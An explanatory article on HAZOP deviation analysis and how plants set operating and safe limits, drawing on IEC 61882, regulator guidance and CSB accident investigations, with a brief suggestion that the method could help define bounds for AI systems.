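# HAZOP deviation analysis and the setting of operating limits, in process plants and for AI systems

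## What a HAZOP study is and what an operating limit is

In a hazard and operability (HAZOP) study, a team of engineers and operators goes through the design of a plant one section at a time and asks how each section could depart from what its designers intended. The method began in the British chemical industry in the 1960s. It is now the most widely used form of process hazard analysis, the general name for structured reviews of what can go wrong in a process. An operating limit is the upper or lower end of the range in which a plant normally runs, such as the highest level in a tank or the lowest flow through a pump. When a HAZOP team finds that too much or too little of something could do harm, someone has to decide where to set the limit.

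The company that runs a fuel tank sets limits on how high the tank can be filled, based on its construction and the time that staff and valves need to stop a delivery. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the example of a tank filled from a pipeline, with a wall 20 meters high and a roof that floats on the liquid inside. The tank is overfull at 19.5 meters, because the floating roof then strikes a stiffening bar. Operators aim to stop filling at 19.02 meters. If filling continues, an alarm sounds at 19.22 meters, and an automatic system shuts off the flow at 19.42 meters.

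American law gives this decision to much the same people. The federal process safety rule, in the eCFR (the online code of regulations), requires a plant to document safe upper and lower limits for such things as temperature, pressure and flow, and an evaluation of what happens outside them. Guidance from OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, makes the employer responsible for setting the limits beyond which conditions count as an upset.

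A process can cross its operating limits without anyone noticing. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of a fire at a fuel depot north of London, describes a petrol tank that had three alarms on its level gauge and, above them, an independent switch meant to close the inlet valves. At 3:05 a.m. on 11 December 2005, the gauge stuck while petrol was still arriving, so the reading never rose high enough to trigger the alarms. The switch also failed because it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, and the installers had not fitted one, thinking its purpose was to prevent tampering. Petrol began to spill from the roof vents about two and a half hours after the gauge stuck. More than 250,000 liters escaped before the vapor exploded, injuring over 40 people and starting a fire that lasted five days. A HAZOP team tries to identify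 sequences like this one while there is still time to change the design.

### The team, the drawings and the worksheet

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, publishes a general guide to the method, IEC 61882. Under the current edition, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), a team begins by dividing the system into parts small enough that it can state the purpose of each one. Process engineers call each part a node, and the team examines one node at a time. A tank and the line that fills it could be one node. Nodes tend to be small where the system is complex or the risk is high.

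A node's design intent is what the designer wants it to do, including the range of conditions specified for it. For the tank, that might be to receive petrol at up to 1,200 cubic meters an hour and hold it below the normal fill level. The team takes each parameter of that intent, such as flow, level or temperature, and combines it with guide words. These are short standard words, such as "more", "less" or "reverse", that suggest ways of departing from the intent. Each combination is a deviation, such as "more level". For every deviation that makes sense, the team asks what could cause it and what would follow.

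A study leader runs the sessions and is responsible for their coverage, preferably with a recorder taking notes. The other members are specialists, who in a process plant usually include someone who designed the node, someone who will operate it and someone who will maintain it. The 2001 edition of IEC 61882 gave the usual team size as four to seven people. Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017), a white paper from a process safety consultancy, notes that the 2016 edition drops those figures, presumably because no single size suits every study.

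In *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, Crawley (2018), a co-author of the Institution of Chemical Engineers' best-practice guides, wants the leader to provoke discussion but never supply the answer, even after seeing the same failure at another plant, because a leader who solves the problem demotivates the team. He also wants the leader to watch for signs of unspoken doubt, such as a raised eyebrow or a slight shake of the head, and to stop the session when people get tired, even in the middle of a node. People can tire in under five minutes. Looking back on the method in 1995, Swann and Preston estimated that a medium-sized chemical plant, with around 1,200 pieces of equipment and piping to consider, would take about 40 meetings.

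A HAZOP team works mainly from piping and instrumentation diagrams (P&IDs), which show the vessels, pipes, valves and instruments and how they connect. IEC asks the team to review the whole information package before the study starts and have errors corrected, since the study can be no better than the description it works from. Even an accurate diagram leaves out details. Crawley recalls a drain on a refrigeration system with a one-way valve whose spring was too strong for the process pressure to open, so no oil could drain through it. The symbol on the diagram did not show the type of valve, and the study missed the fault.

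What the team leaves behind is a worksheet. A finished row holds the deviation, its causes, its consequences, the safeguards already in place, and any action the team recommends, with the person who must deal with it. For a tank like the one at Buncefield, a row written with the benefit of hindsight might look like this:

| Node | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
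| Petrol tank and inlet line | More level | Gauge sticks while the pipeline keeps delivering | Petrol spills from roof vents; vapor cloud, explosion, fire | Independent high-level switch that closes the inlet valves (the gauge alarms do not help, because they depend on the stuck gauge) | Maintenance manager to confirm after every test that the switch is back in its working position |

Engineers use "scenario" to mean the chain from cause to consequence, together with the safeguards meant to interrupt it. The row shows that the tank needs a limit on its level, and why, but does not include the height at which to set it.

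### Origin at ICI

Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then a major British chemical company, developed the method while designing a plant to make phenol. Crawley dates this to 1964, while Rausand (2005), in lecture slides on the method, gives 1963. According to *Safety first* (2016), an article from the Society of Chemical Industry, a team of three met three days a week for four months to go through the design.

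Flavell-While's *Trevor Kletz*, a profile of ICI's best-known safety adviser, credits the idea to Ken Gee, a production manager. Gee took critical examination, a technique ICI used to scrutinize management decisions, and applied it to the phenol plant. Critical examination was part of method study, the systematic questioning of how people do a job. Lihou (1990) lists its key words as what, how, when and where, with "why" added to stimulate further thought. At first the phenol team used the questions to look for alternatives, asking what else a step could achieve or how else the plant could do it. Later the team looked for deviations instead, using the technique to test the design rather than improve it. It found many hazards and operating problems that Flavell-While says would otherwise have gone unforeseen.

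"Operability" is in the name partly because operating problems mattered as much to ICI as hazards did. Its plants were growing fast in the early 1960s, and some of them ran badly. Crawley mentions a para-xylene plant that took about three years to reach full capacity and a vinyl acetate plant that the company abandoned within six months of its first startup.

In 1968 Ron Fawcett and Frank Mitchell led a trial of the fully developed method on a boiler plant, and Crawley dates the method from that trial. The first paper in the open literature, by H. G. Lawley, appeared in 1974. In the same year the Institution of Chemical Engineers offered the first course outside ICI, taught by ICI tutors. It filled up because the explosion at the Nypro works at Flixborough had only recently happened. The Chemical Industries Association published a guide in 1977, which Lihou traces to a report by two ICI engineers,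 Knowlton and Shipley. Trevor Kletz, who did more than most to spread the method, is sometimes credited with inventing it. He said he had not, and that he had been too busy running existing plants at the time to take much interest in the new plant.

IEC 61882 was first published in 2001, and a new edition replaced it in 2016. The 2016 edition describes HAZOP as a way to identify risks instead of hazards, in line with other international standards on risk. Primatech expects this change to have no practical impact on process safety. Both editions use "part" instead of "node", and the 2016 edition uses "property" or "characteristic" instead of "parameter", because IEC writes for many industries, not only chemical plants.

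### Operating limits, safe limits, alarms and trips

The terms for limits are less consistent than those for HAZOP. Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common*, written by two consultants from their experience of plant audits, places them on a single scale. If a process normally runs between 100 and 120 °C, those temperatures are its lower and upper operating limits. Safety, product quality and ease of running all help determine them. When the temperature leaves this range, operators start looking for the problem or the control system acts to bring it back.

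Further out lies the safe limit, the value beyond which the equipment or the process counts as unsafe. It usually comes from design data, and it may or may not have some margin beyond it before the worst happens. The gap between the operating limit and the safe limit is where people and machines have room to respond, though the time available can be very short. To complete the scale for the hot process, suppose an alarm at 125 °C, a trip at 140 °C and a safe limit at 150 °C. The tank has the same four marks, if its overfill level counts as its safe limit:

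| Mark | Hot process | Fuel tank | What happens there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper operating limit | 120 °C | 19.02 m | Operators or controls correct the process, or end the filling |
| Alarm | 125 °C | 19.22 m | A signal calls on an operator to act |
| Trip | 140 °C | 19.42 m | An automatic system stops or isolates the process |
| Upper safe limit | 150 °C | 19.5 m | Beyond this, damage or a release is possible |

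HSE counts the operator as part of an alarm, along with a sensor, a device that announces the problem, and something the operator can move, such as a valve. The operator has to notice the signal, diagnose the problem, plan a response and carry it out before the process passes the point of no return. Lack of time is one of the main reasons operators fail. Engineers who calculate risk under HSE's guidance must assume that an ordinary alarm, one that does not meet the formal standard for safety systems, will fail at least one time in ten.

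A trip works without any action by the operator. For large petrol tanks, HSE prefers automatic protection that is physically and electrically separate from the gauge the operators use. It treats the alarm set below the trip level mainly as a way to ensure the trip is seldom needed.

Alarm and trip settings are easy to mistake for limits. Chemical Processing reports that some plants point to the alarm settings in their control system when an auditor asks for their operating limits, although many of those settings exist for quality or convenience. Others keep one set of "limits" and cannot show whether they are operating limits or safe limits. An operator reading such a table cannot tell whether exceeding a value would spoil a batch or burst a vessel.

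The phrase "safe operating limit" makes this worse. Many companies use it, but the American rule has only safe limits and operating limits, and the combined phrase suggests that safety alone determined the operating range. Some companies may use it to mean the 120 °C figure and others the 150 °C figure. The term "operating window" causes similar confusion. The glossary of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) defines it by the safe upper and lower limits within which equipment can function without failure, a much wider range than most operators would call normal. It is better to avoid "safe operating limit" and use "operating limit" and "safe limit" as separate terms.

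A large process can need hundreds of these values. The HAZOP study seems to help in setting them, since the worksheet row for the tank identifies the level as a variable that needs a limit and traces what happens without one. But according to Chemical Processing, hazard analyses typically do not provide the limits themselves, and the plant has to look for those in its design information.

The same analysis might also produce bounds for AI systems. A bound is a checkable restriction on what a system does or uses, such as a spending cap, a permission or a required order of steps. The method can be used outside process plants. In IEC's guide, a part can be a step in a procedure, a signal in a control system or a clause in a contract, and the worked examples include a train protection system and an emergency plan. An AI system that pays invoices also has an intent, and it could deviate from it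 by paying too much, paying late or paying someone else. But it may lack an equivalent of the stiffening bar at 19.5 meters, a physical fact from which to work backward to a number.

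## How guide words turn a design intent into deviations, causes and safeguards

### Design intent as a range

A HAZOP team cannot look for departures from a design intent until someone has written the intent down. IEC defines the intent as a range of behavior, which works better than a single value. If a reactor's designer wrote only "110 °C", then 111 °C would be a deviation, though no reactor holds its temperature that exactly. With a range of "100 to 120 °C", "more temperature" starts at 120 °C, and the team does not need to discuss ordinary variation within the range. NSW Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), official advice for hazardous plants in the Australian state of New South Wales, likewise describes a deviation as taking operating conditions outside the design range.

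For anything that varies along a scale, a well-written intent already contains the numbers where "more" and "less" begin, and the team takes them as given. Other items in an intent have no scale. IEC suggests describing a part by the material it takes in, where that material comes from, what the part does with it and where the result goes. Haugen and Rausand's lecture slides, *Risk Assessment 9. HAZOP*, show a worksheet with a box for each of these at the top. On the inlet line of a petrol tank, the flow can vary up to a maximum, but the liquid is either petrol or not, and it goes to either the right tank or a wrong one.

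Leaving an item out of the intent can do more harm than describing it loosely, because the team won't consider the item's deviations and the worksheet won't show that they are missing. Primatech's *HAZOP Fundamentals* (2018) gives the example of a mixing step in which acid must be added to water. A team that recorded only the quantities and the temperature could consider too much acid, too little water and too much heat without asking what happens if the acid goes in first. Water poured into concentrated acid can boil on contact and throw acid out of the vessel. Primatech also lists pipe specifications, the relief function of a piece of equipment, the heating of a building and the banked area around a tank. Piping diagrams do not always show these items.

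Baybutt (2016), in *Design intent for hazard and operability studies*, argues that teams often generate deviations from a short checklist of parameters and probably miss scenarios as a result. *Design Intent for HAZOP Studies*, a note from his firm, Primatech, adds that no universal standard defines what a design intent must contain and that most HAZOP texts pay little attention to the question. Primatech recommends that the team first write out the intent of each node and then draw the parameters from it. IEC says the chosen properties should cover every aspect of the intent, but it calls the choice partly subjective because several different sets could work. A team therefore has no outside list it can use to check that it has covered everything.

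A longer checklist would not solve this. Crawley complains that teams wasted valuable time by repeatedly bringing up the same parameters without asking whether they had any part in the process. A standard list can be too short for one node and too long for the next.

According to IEC, most documented design intents cover only basic functions under normal operating conditions. Haugen and Rausand want the team to consider seven modes for each node: normal running, reduced throughput, routine start-up, routine shutdown, emergency shutdown, commissioning and any special modes. A column that normally runs hot and full is cold and empty when start-up begins, so the normal range is of little use then, and the team needs a separate statement of what should happen.

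### The guide words

Most teams use the same seven guide words. IEC adds four for time and order, which matter most in batch processes, where operators carry out steps in sequence. The table's meanings for the first seven follow Primatech's *Understanding HAZOP Deviations*.

| Guide word | Meaning | Example in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| No | None of the intent happens, and nothing else does | A blockage stops the flow in a pipe |
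| More | A quantity is too great | Fouling in a heat exchanger lets a vessel get too hot |
| Less | A quantity is too small | A leak lowers the pressure in a vessel |
| As well as | All of the intent happens, together with something else | Water gets into heating oil |
| Part of | Only some of the intent happens | A mixture lacks one of its ingredients |
| Reverse | The opposite of the intent happens | Liquid flows backward when a system shuts down |
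| Other than | None of the intent happens, and something different does | Operators transfer the wrong liquid |
| Early | Too soon by the clock | A delivery arrives while the tank is still full |
| Late | Too late by the clock | An operator turns on the cooling water ten minutes late |
| Before | Too soon in a sequence | Heating starts before mixing |
| After | Too late in a sequence | A catalyst goes in after heating, when the recipe puts it first |

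"No", "more" and "less" change an amount, with "no" meaning none. The other four of the original seven guide words change the kind of thing that happens. A Chemical Industries Association table, reproduced by the NSW Department of Planning, classes "as well as" as a quantitative increase and "part of" as a quantitative decrease, whereas the IEC classes both as qualitative. The IEC's reading fits the examples better, because water in heating oil is dangerous even when the amount of oil, its flow and its temperature are all as intended.

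Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues, in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*, divide the guide words into finer categories. They put "no" in its own category and classify "reverse" and "other than" as substitutions, because something else replaces the intent.

The distinction affects what sort of limit can follow. A word that changes an amount points in one direction along a scale, so "more pressure" suggests an upper limit and "less flow" a lower one. "Early" and "late" also have a scale, in minutes or hours, but "before" and "after" do not, because the catalyst either went in first or did not. Words that change the kind of event rarely suggest a number.

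Teams can add their own guide words, but IEC's guide requires them to choose the words before the examination starts. Haugen and Rausand include "faster", "slower" and "where else", plus "unclear" and "step omitted" for written procedures. Primatech discourages additions because it holds that any conceivable deviation can come from one of the seven guide words. It considers "maximum" too specific to be useful and "vary" too general. Its claim depends on the design intent being complete, because no guide word can produce a deviation from a parameter that nobody listed.

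### Combinations that fail, overlap or mean too much

IEC describes the guide words and properties as a grid, with one possible deviation in each cell. Some cells are empty because the combination, such as "no temperature", has no meaning. Applying seven guide words to flow, level, pressure and temperature would give 28 combinations, but a list from Orica Risk Engineering (formerly ICI Australia Engineering), which the NSW Department of Planning reprints, includes only 11 of them. Flow can be high, low, zero or reverse, level can be high, low or empty, and pressure and temperature can be high or low. The list describes other possibilities in plain phrases, such as "impurities", "change in concentration" and "reactions".

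Crawley says that leaders in the 1980s tended to apply every guide word to every parameter, even when the combination was meaningless. Team members got so used to this that they objected when a leader left out a combination for good reason. He now recommends that the leader and the project's engineers work out a grid of guide words and parameters for the particular process in advance, and IEC also expects the leader to select the combinations. This saves time, but the team may never discuss a combination that the leader has removed.

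A combination of guide word and parameter can sound like nonsense and still matter. With "as well as flow", the team asks what else could happen while the liquid is flowing. Primatech gives two answers, foaming and a chemical reaction. A monomer's molecules can link into long chains, and if they start to do so inside the pipe, they may block it. Crawley describes a case from the design of the Clyde oil platform in 1984. The proposed diverter, a device for venting shallow pockets of high-pressure gas during drilling, could discharge in two directions. Using "as well as", the team found that the arrangement was unreliable and that its bends would erode. Clyde became the first platform in the world to drill with a single-direction diverter. Deepwater Horizon, which exploded in 2010, had a two-way diverter similar to the one the Clyde team rejected.

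Two cells can also lead to the same event. A chemical reaction comes up under "as well as flow", where it happens in addition to the flow, and again under "other than flow", where it happens instead of the flow. Primatech accepts such overlap as normal. It takes some meeting time, but the second discussion may turn up a cause that the first one missed.

Confusing a deviation with its cause or consequence is a more serious mistake. Suppose a team applies "reverse" to a maintenance step that replaces a one-way valve. Under Primatech's reading, the deviation is a valve installed backward, and poor maintenance would be the cause. A team studying the pipe itself would list the backward valve as a cause of "no flow". The same fact can therefore be a deviation or a cause, depending on which intent the team is examining. Primatech's test is to ask which aspect of the process has changed. If one ingredient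 is missing, that aspect is composition, and the guide word is "part of".

"Other than" is the loosest of the seven guide words. Strictly, it means complete substitution, as when a tanker driver unloads the wrong chemical. The Chemical Industries Association's table also labels it "miscellaneous" and uses it for start-up, shutdown, alternative modes of operation, a change of catalyst and corrosion. Corrosion does not replace the intent, at least not at first. The loose use lets teams raise matters that a documented intent tends to omit, but a prompt that can mean almost anything does little to direct their attention. Its usefulness depends heavily on the team's experience.

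### From a deviation to an action

In the session the NSW Department of Planning describes, the process designer outlines the purpose of a section of plant and displays its diagram. The team picks a first pipeline, usually one that brings a major flow of material into the section, and someone marks it with a dotted line. The designer then explains that pipeline fully, including its operating conditions, instruments and protective systems, and the leader starts on the guide words. When the team has gone through them all, someone highlights the whole line and the team moves to the next. Primatech allows about two hours for a small, simple node and four to six hours or more for a complex one.

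For each deviation, such as "more flow", the team first asks whether it is possible. If it is, the team asks whether it would be hazardous or stop the plant from running efficiently, and whether the operator would know about it. The team then asks what change would prevent the deviation, make it less likely or protect against the consequences, and whether that change would be worth its cost. The team may decide to accept the hazard. If it wants a change, it does not have to design the solution on the spot, and the department advises teams to defer hard problems so that the study can continue.

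Analysts identify the causes of a deviation before its consequences because different causes may lead to different results. Mocellin and colleagues divide causes into hardware, software (including instructions and procedures), people and outside events. Haugen and Rausand recommend starting with the causes that could have the worst consequences.

When the team assesses a consequence, Mocellin and colleagues want it to ignore the protective systems already in the design. A team that counted on a relief valve from the start might write "no consequence" and never ask what would happen if the valve stuck. Only after describing the unprotected outcome does the team consider the safeguards. Haugen and Rausand sort these by what they do:

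| What the safeguard does | Example |
|---|---|
| Detects the deviation | An alarm |
| Compensates for it | A controller that cuts the feed to an overfull vessel |
| Prevents it | A blanket of inert gas over a flammable liquid |
| Stops it from getting worse | A trip |
| Relieves the process | A pressure relief valve |

An alarm, a trip and a relief valve each act at a set value, so anyone who chooses one also has to choose that value. An inert gas blanket protects the tank continuously, not only when a reading becomes dangerous.

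Many teams record only the deviations that need attention. The department accepts this in most cases, but wants existing safeguards recorded even where the team asks for nothing new, so that nobody later removes one without knowing what it was for. After finishing the individual lines, the team reviews the whole diagram using broader prompts such as "commissioning", "breakdown" and "effluent". Primatech similarly recommends a "global node" for events that affect many nodes at once, such as a flood or a power failure.

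### A worked example from New South Wales

The department's guidelines include a complete study of a fictional refinery that recovers kerosene from dirty solvent returned by engine repairers. The waste kerosene runs by gravity through a valve set to the desired flow and into a distillation column. A gas-fired furnace heats oil, which a pump circulates through a reboiler, a heat exchanger that boils the kerosene. A temperature controller on the column adjusts the furnace's gas valve. Kerosene vapor passes from the column to a water-cooled condenser, which vents gases that do not condense, and the clean liquid collects in a receiver.

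The five-person team filled 15 rows and made 13 recommendations. It used "high", "low" and "zero" for "more", "less" and "no". Five of the rows, with the intent of each node added and the standard guide words restored, run as follows:

| Node and intent | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed line: kerosene enters the column at the set rate | More flow | Flow controller fault | Column overfills and stops working | None listed | Independent high-flow alarm |
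| Column: kerosene boils and the vapor leaves | More pressure | Condenser loses its cooling water | No adverse effect, because the condenser vent relieves the pressure | None listed | High-pressure alarm, and a trip that closes the gas valve |
| Condenser: vapor turns to liquid | Reverse flow | Equipment cools after shutdown | Air enters through the vent | None listed | Consider a nitrogen purge |
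| Hot oil circuit: oil carries heat to the reboiler | Less flow | Circulation pump fails | Furnace overheats | None listed | Flow sensor that shuts off the gas |
| Hot oil circuit: only oil circulates | Water as well as oil | Moist air enters through a vent | Water turns to steam and explodes | None listed | Nitrogen connection on the vent; steam vents at high points |

In the first row, the extra feed cools the column and raises its liquid level. The reboiler supplies more heat to hold the temperature, so the fault may not be obvious at first. Once the reboiler reaches its capacity, the liquid keeps rising until it floods the reboiler's outlet line, and the column stops operating. In the hot oil circuit, automatic control makes a pump failure worse. Heat no longer reaches the column, so the temperature controller opens the gas valve further. The furnace then burns harder while the oil that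 should carry its heat away is barely moving.

The row on column pressure breaks the rule that the team should ignore protection when judging consequences. The team put the vent in the consequence column, concluded there was no adverse effect, and left the safeguard column blank. Anyone who later wanted to block or move the vent would find nothing under "safeguards" to warn them. The team still recommended an alarm and a trip, and explained in its report that relying on the vent in this way is undesirable.

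Loss of cooling water came up again when the team reached the condenser. There the consequence was "excess pressure", and the team recommended a backup water supply, a temperature sensor on the vent and a different arrangement of the water lines. The team judged the same event differently at the two nodes, which was useful because the first discussion led to a way of stopping the heat and the second to ways of keeping the condenser working.

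The last row results from one of the study's own recommendations. The team had noticed that hot oil expands and could burst a pipe, so it recommended a surge tank to give the oil room. The tank needs a vent, through which moist air can enter and leave water in the oil. When the oil heats up again, the water flashes into steam. The team caught this because it examined the tank as a new piece of plant with its own design intent.

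Low flow and zero flow in the feed line needed no action because the temperature controller would turn down the gas. The first cause listed for both is a failed feed pump, but in the plant description the kerosene arrives by gravity. A real team would want to resolve this mismatch before relying on either document.

### What the study changed on the drawing

Five of the recommendations needed more analysis after the meetings. That analysis confirmed the value of a nitrogen supply and determined where the surge tank would go. The backup cooling water was rejected as unjustified. The refinery then issued a revised diagram.

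| Equipment | Original design | Revised design |
|---|---|---|
| Feed line | Flow control valve | Adds an independent high-flow alarm |
| Column | Temperature and level controllers | Adds level, pressure and temperature alarms; high pressure or high temperature now closes the gas valve |
| Condenser | Water cooling and a vent | Water runs in the opposite direction to the vapor; adds a temperature sensor on the vent and a nitrogen bleed for shutdowns |
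| Product receiver | Level controller and pump | Adds an independent high-level alarm and a no-flow switch on the pump's outlet |
| Hot oil circuit | Closed circuit with furnace, pump and reboiler | Adds a surge tank under nitrogen; low oil flow or a high furnace temperature now shuts off the gas |

The main equipment stays where it was, with one new tank. Most of the changes are instruments, alarms and trips. Trips can now cut off the gas based on any of four readings: column pressure, column temperature, oil flow and furnace temperature. This provides several ways to detect a problem, but the trips may share a weakness. The team listed a gas valve stuck open as one cause of an overheated furnace. A trip that closes the same valve would not help then, and the recommendation for the furnace does not specify a second valve.

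### What a completed row contains about a limit

Like the row for the petrol tank, the refinery's rows show which variables need a limit and why. Five of them give the following:

| Variable | Limit needed | Cause to guard against | Consequence beyond the limit | What must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed flow | Upper | Flow controller fault | Column floods and stops working | Operator, warned by an independent alarm |
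| Column level | Upper | Level controller fault | Reboiler outlet line floods | Operator, warned by an alarm independent of the controller |
| Column pressure | Upper | Loss of cooling water | Excess pressure in column and condenser | Trip that closes the gas valve |
| Hot oil flow | Lower | Circulation pump failure | Furnace overheats | Trip that shuts off the gas |
| Receiver level | Lower | Level controller or outlet valve fault | Pump runs dry and is damaged | No-flow switch on the pump's outlet |

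The guide word gives the direction of the deviation, and the cause shows which instruments the safeguard cannot rely on. A faulty level controller can overfill the column, so the high-level alarm needs its own sensor, which the gauge alarms at Buncefield lacked. The consequence affects how much independence is worth paying for in a safeguard. The refinery's team allowed the column's low-level alarm to share the controller's sensor, even though the same controller could cause a low level, because a low level would cause only lost production.

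The variable in the deviation is not always the best one to limit. The team found that a low level in the product receiver could leave the pump running dry, and at first considered a low-level alarm. In the later analysis, a switch that detects loss of flow from the pump was chosen instead, because it would also respond to a blocked pipe or a valve closed by mistake. Some rows produce no upper or lower limit. For example, the refinery keeps air out of the cooling column by feeding in nitrogen.

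None of the 13 recommendations includes a set value. The closest is the one for the column's high-level alarm, which places the alarm above the normal control level and below the reboiler outlet line, so an engineer with the column's dimensions could begin to work out a height. For the high-pressure trip on the same column, the team recorded no pressure and nothing from which to calculate one.

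## How a limit gets its number

The pressure for that trip would have to come from the column's design documents, the usual source of values for limits. Chemical Processing still advises auditors to check the HAZOP worksheets to find limits that the plant never set.

### What auditors look for in a worksheet

The auditor compares the plant's table of limits with the worksheets from its latest hazard analysis. If the worksheets show that a high flow can lead to a chemical release, the table should include an upper limit for that flow. The auditor can also check the safeguards column. If the team relied on a relief valve, the table should include a pressure limit. Chemical Processing warns that a table may lack many of the variables it needs, often because the people who wrote it never looked at the hazard analysis.

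The comparison can also cast doubt on a value. Suppose the table gives 100 pounds per square inch (psi) as the upper safe limit for a vessel whose relief valve opens at 150 psi. One of the figures may be wrong, or the lower one may protect something other than the vessel. The auditor has to ask which is true, because a worksheet that lists "relief valve" as a safeguard does not explain either figure.

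Operating limits therefore come only partly from HAZOP. The study shows which limits a plant needs and why, while design data and tests supply the value at which harm begins. Engineers then need the cause the HAZOP team identified to calculate how far from that value to act.

Much of this division comes from the guide words. Wu and Lind (2017), in *Combining empirical knowledge and first principles qualitative and quantitative models in HAZOP*, distinguish scales that only classify or rank from scales that measure. "More pressure" ranks one pressure above another without measuring the difference, so nobody can subtract a margin from it. A team may still write a figure on its worksheet, but usually one copied from a data sheet.

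### Where the safe limit comes from

To set a pressure limit, engineers usually start with the vessel's rating. The designer calculates how much pressure the walls, welds and nozzles can hold at a given temperature, and the manufacturer stamps the result on a nameplate. The rating includes a temperature because steel weakens when hot. Some steels also turn brittle in the cold, so the design file may also contain a minimum temperature.

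The vessel's rating does not cover what its contents might do, so chemists test them by calorimetry, which measures the heat a reaction gives off. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) has commissioned such tests after several explosions. CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The laboratory seals a sample in a small cell and heats it in steps, waiting after each one to see whether the sample goes on warming by itself. Once it does, the instrument prevents heat from escaping and records temperature and pressure until the reaction ends.

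The test prevents heat loss because a large reactor has little surface for its volume and cools more slowly than a laboratory flask. A mixture that seems stable in a flask can therefore run away in a reactor. The test gives the temperature at which self-heating starts, which may become a safe limit. It also shows how fast the mixture produces heat and gas, which engineers need to know to size the cooling system and the relief valve.

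Engineers use flammability data to set limits on concentration. Methane burns in air only when it is between about 5 and 15 percent of the mixture by volume, so a plant that must keep methane and air from igniting might take 5 percent as its upper safe limit. If the plant fills the space with nitrogen instead, it needs an upper limit on oxygen. Laboratories measure these values at a stated temperature and pressure. The flammable range usually widens as a gas gets hotter, so a handbook figure measured at room temperature can be too high for a hot vessel.

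Corrosion thins a vessel's wall over years. Suppose the wall must be 9 millimeters thick to hold the vessel's rated pressure, starts at 12 millimeters and loses 0.2 millimeters a year. After 15 years the owner must lower the rating, repair the vessel or replace it. Corrosion often speeds up with temperature, so a plant may set an upper operating limit at a temperature that would halve the vessel's life if sustained, even though a day at that temperature would do no harm.

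When several of these sources apply to the same variable, the strictest one determines the safe limit. If a vessel can withstand 250 °C but its contents start to decompose at 180 °C, an engineer who checks only the vessel's nameplate will set the limit 70 degrees too high. Two American companies made mistakes of this kind. One had not done a HAZOP study, and the other made its mistake after a HAZOP study had led it to test for the hazard.

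### T2 Laboratories

T2 Laboratories made a gasoline additive in a 2,450-gallon reactor in Jacksonville, Florida. On 19 December 2007, during the company's 175th batch, the reactor burst and its contents exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT, killing four people and injuring 32. CSB's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) considered contamination, wrong quantities and overheating, and concluded that insufficient cooling was the only credible cause.

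In the first step of the process, molten sodium reacted with a hydrocarbon in a solvent called diglyme. Operators heated the mixture to about 300 °F (149 °C) and then stopped heating it, because the reaction was now producing its own heat. At about 360 °F (182 °C) they started the cooling water, which came from the city supply through a single valve, with no backup immediately available.

The CSB had a laboratory run 12 small tests based on T2's recipe. In sealed cells, the intended reaction took place at about 350°F (177°C). Above 390°F (199°C), a second, more violent reaction began between the sodium and the solvent. At its peak, it raised the temperature by 2,340°F a minute and the pressure by 32,000 psi a minute, and it burst the cells. T2 normally ran this step only about 40°F below the temperature where the second reaction began.

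One of the owners, a chemist, had run about 110 test batches in a one-liter reactor before the company built the plant. None went above 380°F, ten degrees below the temperature at which the second reaction starts. The small reactor had not needed cooling and sometimes needed extra heat, so the tests did not show how much cooling the full-size reactor would need.

One of T2's design consultants identified the need for a HAZOP study while the company was scaling up the process, but CSB found no evidence that T2 ever did one. CSB concluded that a comprehensive study would likely have shown the need to test how much heat the reaction released and how fast, and what the cooling and relief systems could handle. It did not suggest that a HAZOP team would have found the 390°F figure by discussion. A team that applied "more temperature" to this reactor would have identified loss of cooling as a cause.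 It would then have had to ask what the mixture does above 360°F and, if nobody knew, to call for a test.

A study might also have missed the possibility of a runaway reaction. The same CSB report describes a 1998 explosion at Morton International, a New Jersey dye manufacturer whose two hazard analyses had not considered one. At T2, three of the first ten batches had heated up unexpectedly, and each time the company adjusted the recipe and carried on. A HAZOP team would have had those batches to discuss, but it could have explained them away as the owners did.

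The pressure relief at T2 shows how misleading a vessel's rating can be. The reactor was rated for 600 psi, and employees recalled that its rupture disk, a metal membrane that bursts at a set pressure, was set at 400 psi. CSB calculated that, despite this 200 psi margin, a relief device of any size set at 400 psi would probably have failed to save the reactor once the second reaction had started. At the peak rate in the tests, the pressure would climb from 400 to 600 psi in less than half a second.

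A disk set at 75 psi, one-eighth of the vessel's rating, would likely have prevented the explosion. It would have burst during the first reaction, while the mixture was still below 390°F. At the lower pressure the liquids would have boiled off, carrying away heat and some of the reactants, and the second reaction would probably never have begun. Choosing that setting required knowing the 390°F threshold, which only a test of the chemicals could reveal.

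### A HAZOP that led to a test

D.D. Williamson made caramel coloring in Louisville, Kentucky. After a vessel exploded there in 2003 and killed a worker, the CSB recommended that the company start evaluating its hazards. In 2008, a consulting firm led a HAZOP study, and the team recommended that the company investigate the heat of reaction between two ingredients, ammonium bisulfite and ammonia.

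In 2012, to answer the question the study had raised, the company had a laboratory test the whole recipe for one product, which also contained corn syrup, phosphoric acid and water. In a closed container the mixture heated up sharply and gave off gas that did not condense. From these results a consultant calculated that the relief valves on the two reactors used for that product were too small. The company replaced them with valves whose openings were about two and a half times as large. The team may have suspected the wrong ingredients, because CSB's later tests of another recipe traced a similar reaction to the sugar alone. The 2012 test still revealed the hazard because it included every ingredient.

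The company did not test its other recipes or add the new valves to its HAZOP records. In 2021 it installed another reactor, Reactor 6, with a relief system copied from one that still had the smaller valve. Its own review of the change called for a process hazard analysis, but the plant decided it could skip this because the design was a copy. Givaudan, a Swiss flavor company, bought the business later that year.

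On 12 November 2024, the valve on Reactor 6's vent pipe closed during a batch and would not open. The 2008 team had listed a blocked vent valve as a cause of high pressure, but not decomposing sugar. With the vent closed, the reactor could not cool by releasing steam, and the sugar decomposed faster and faster. The reactor burst 18 minutes after the valve closed, killing two employees. The CSB found that the relief system would have needed to be four times larger.

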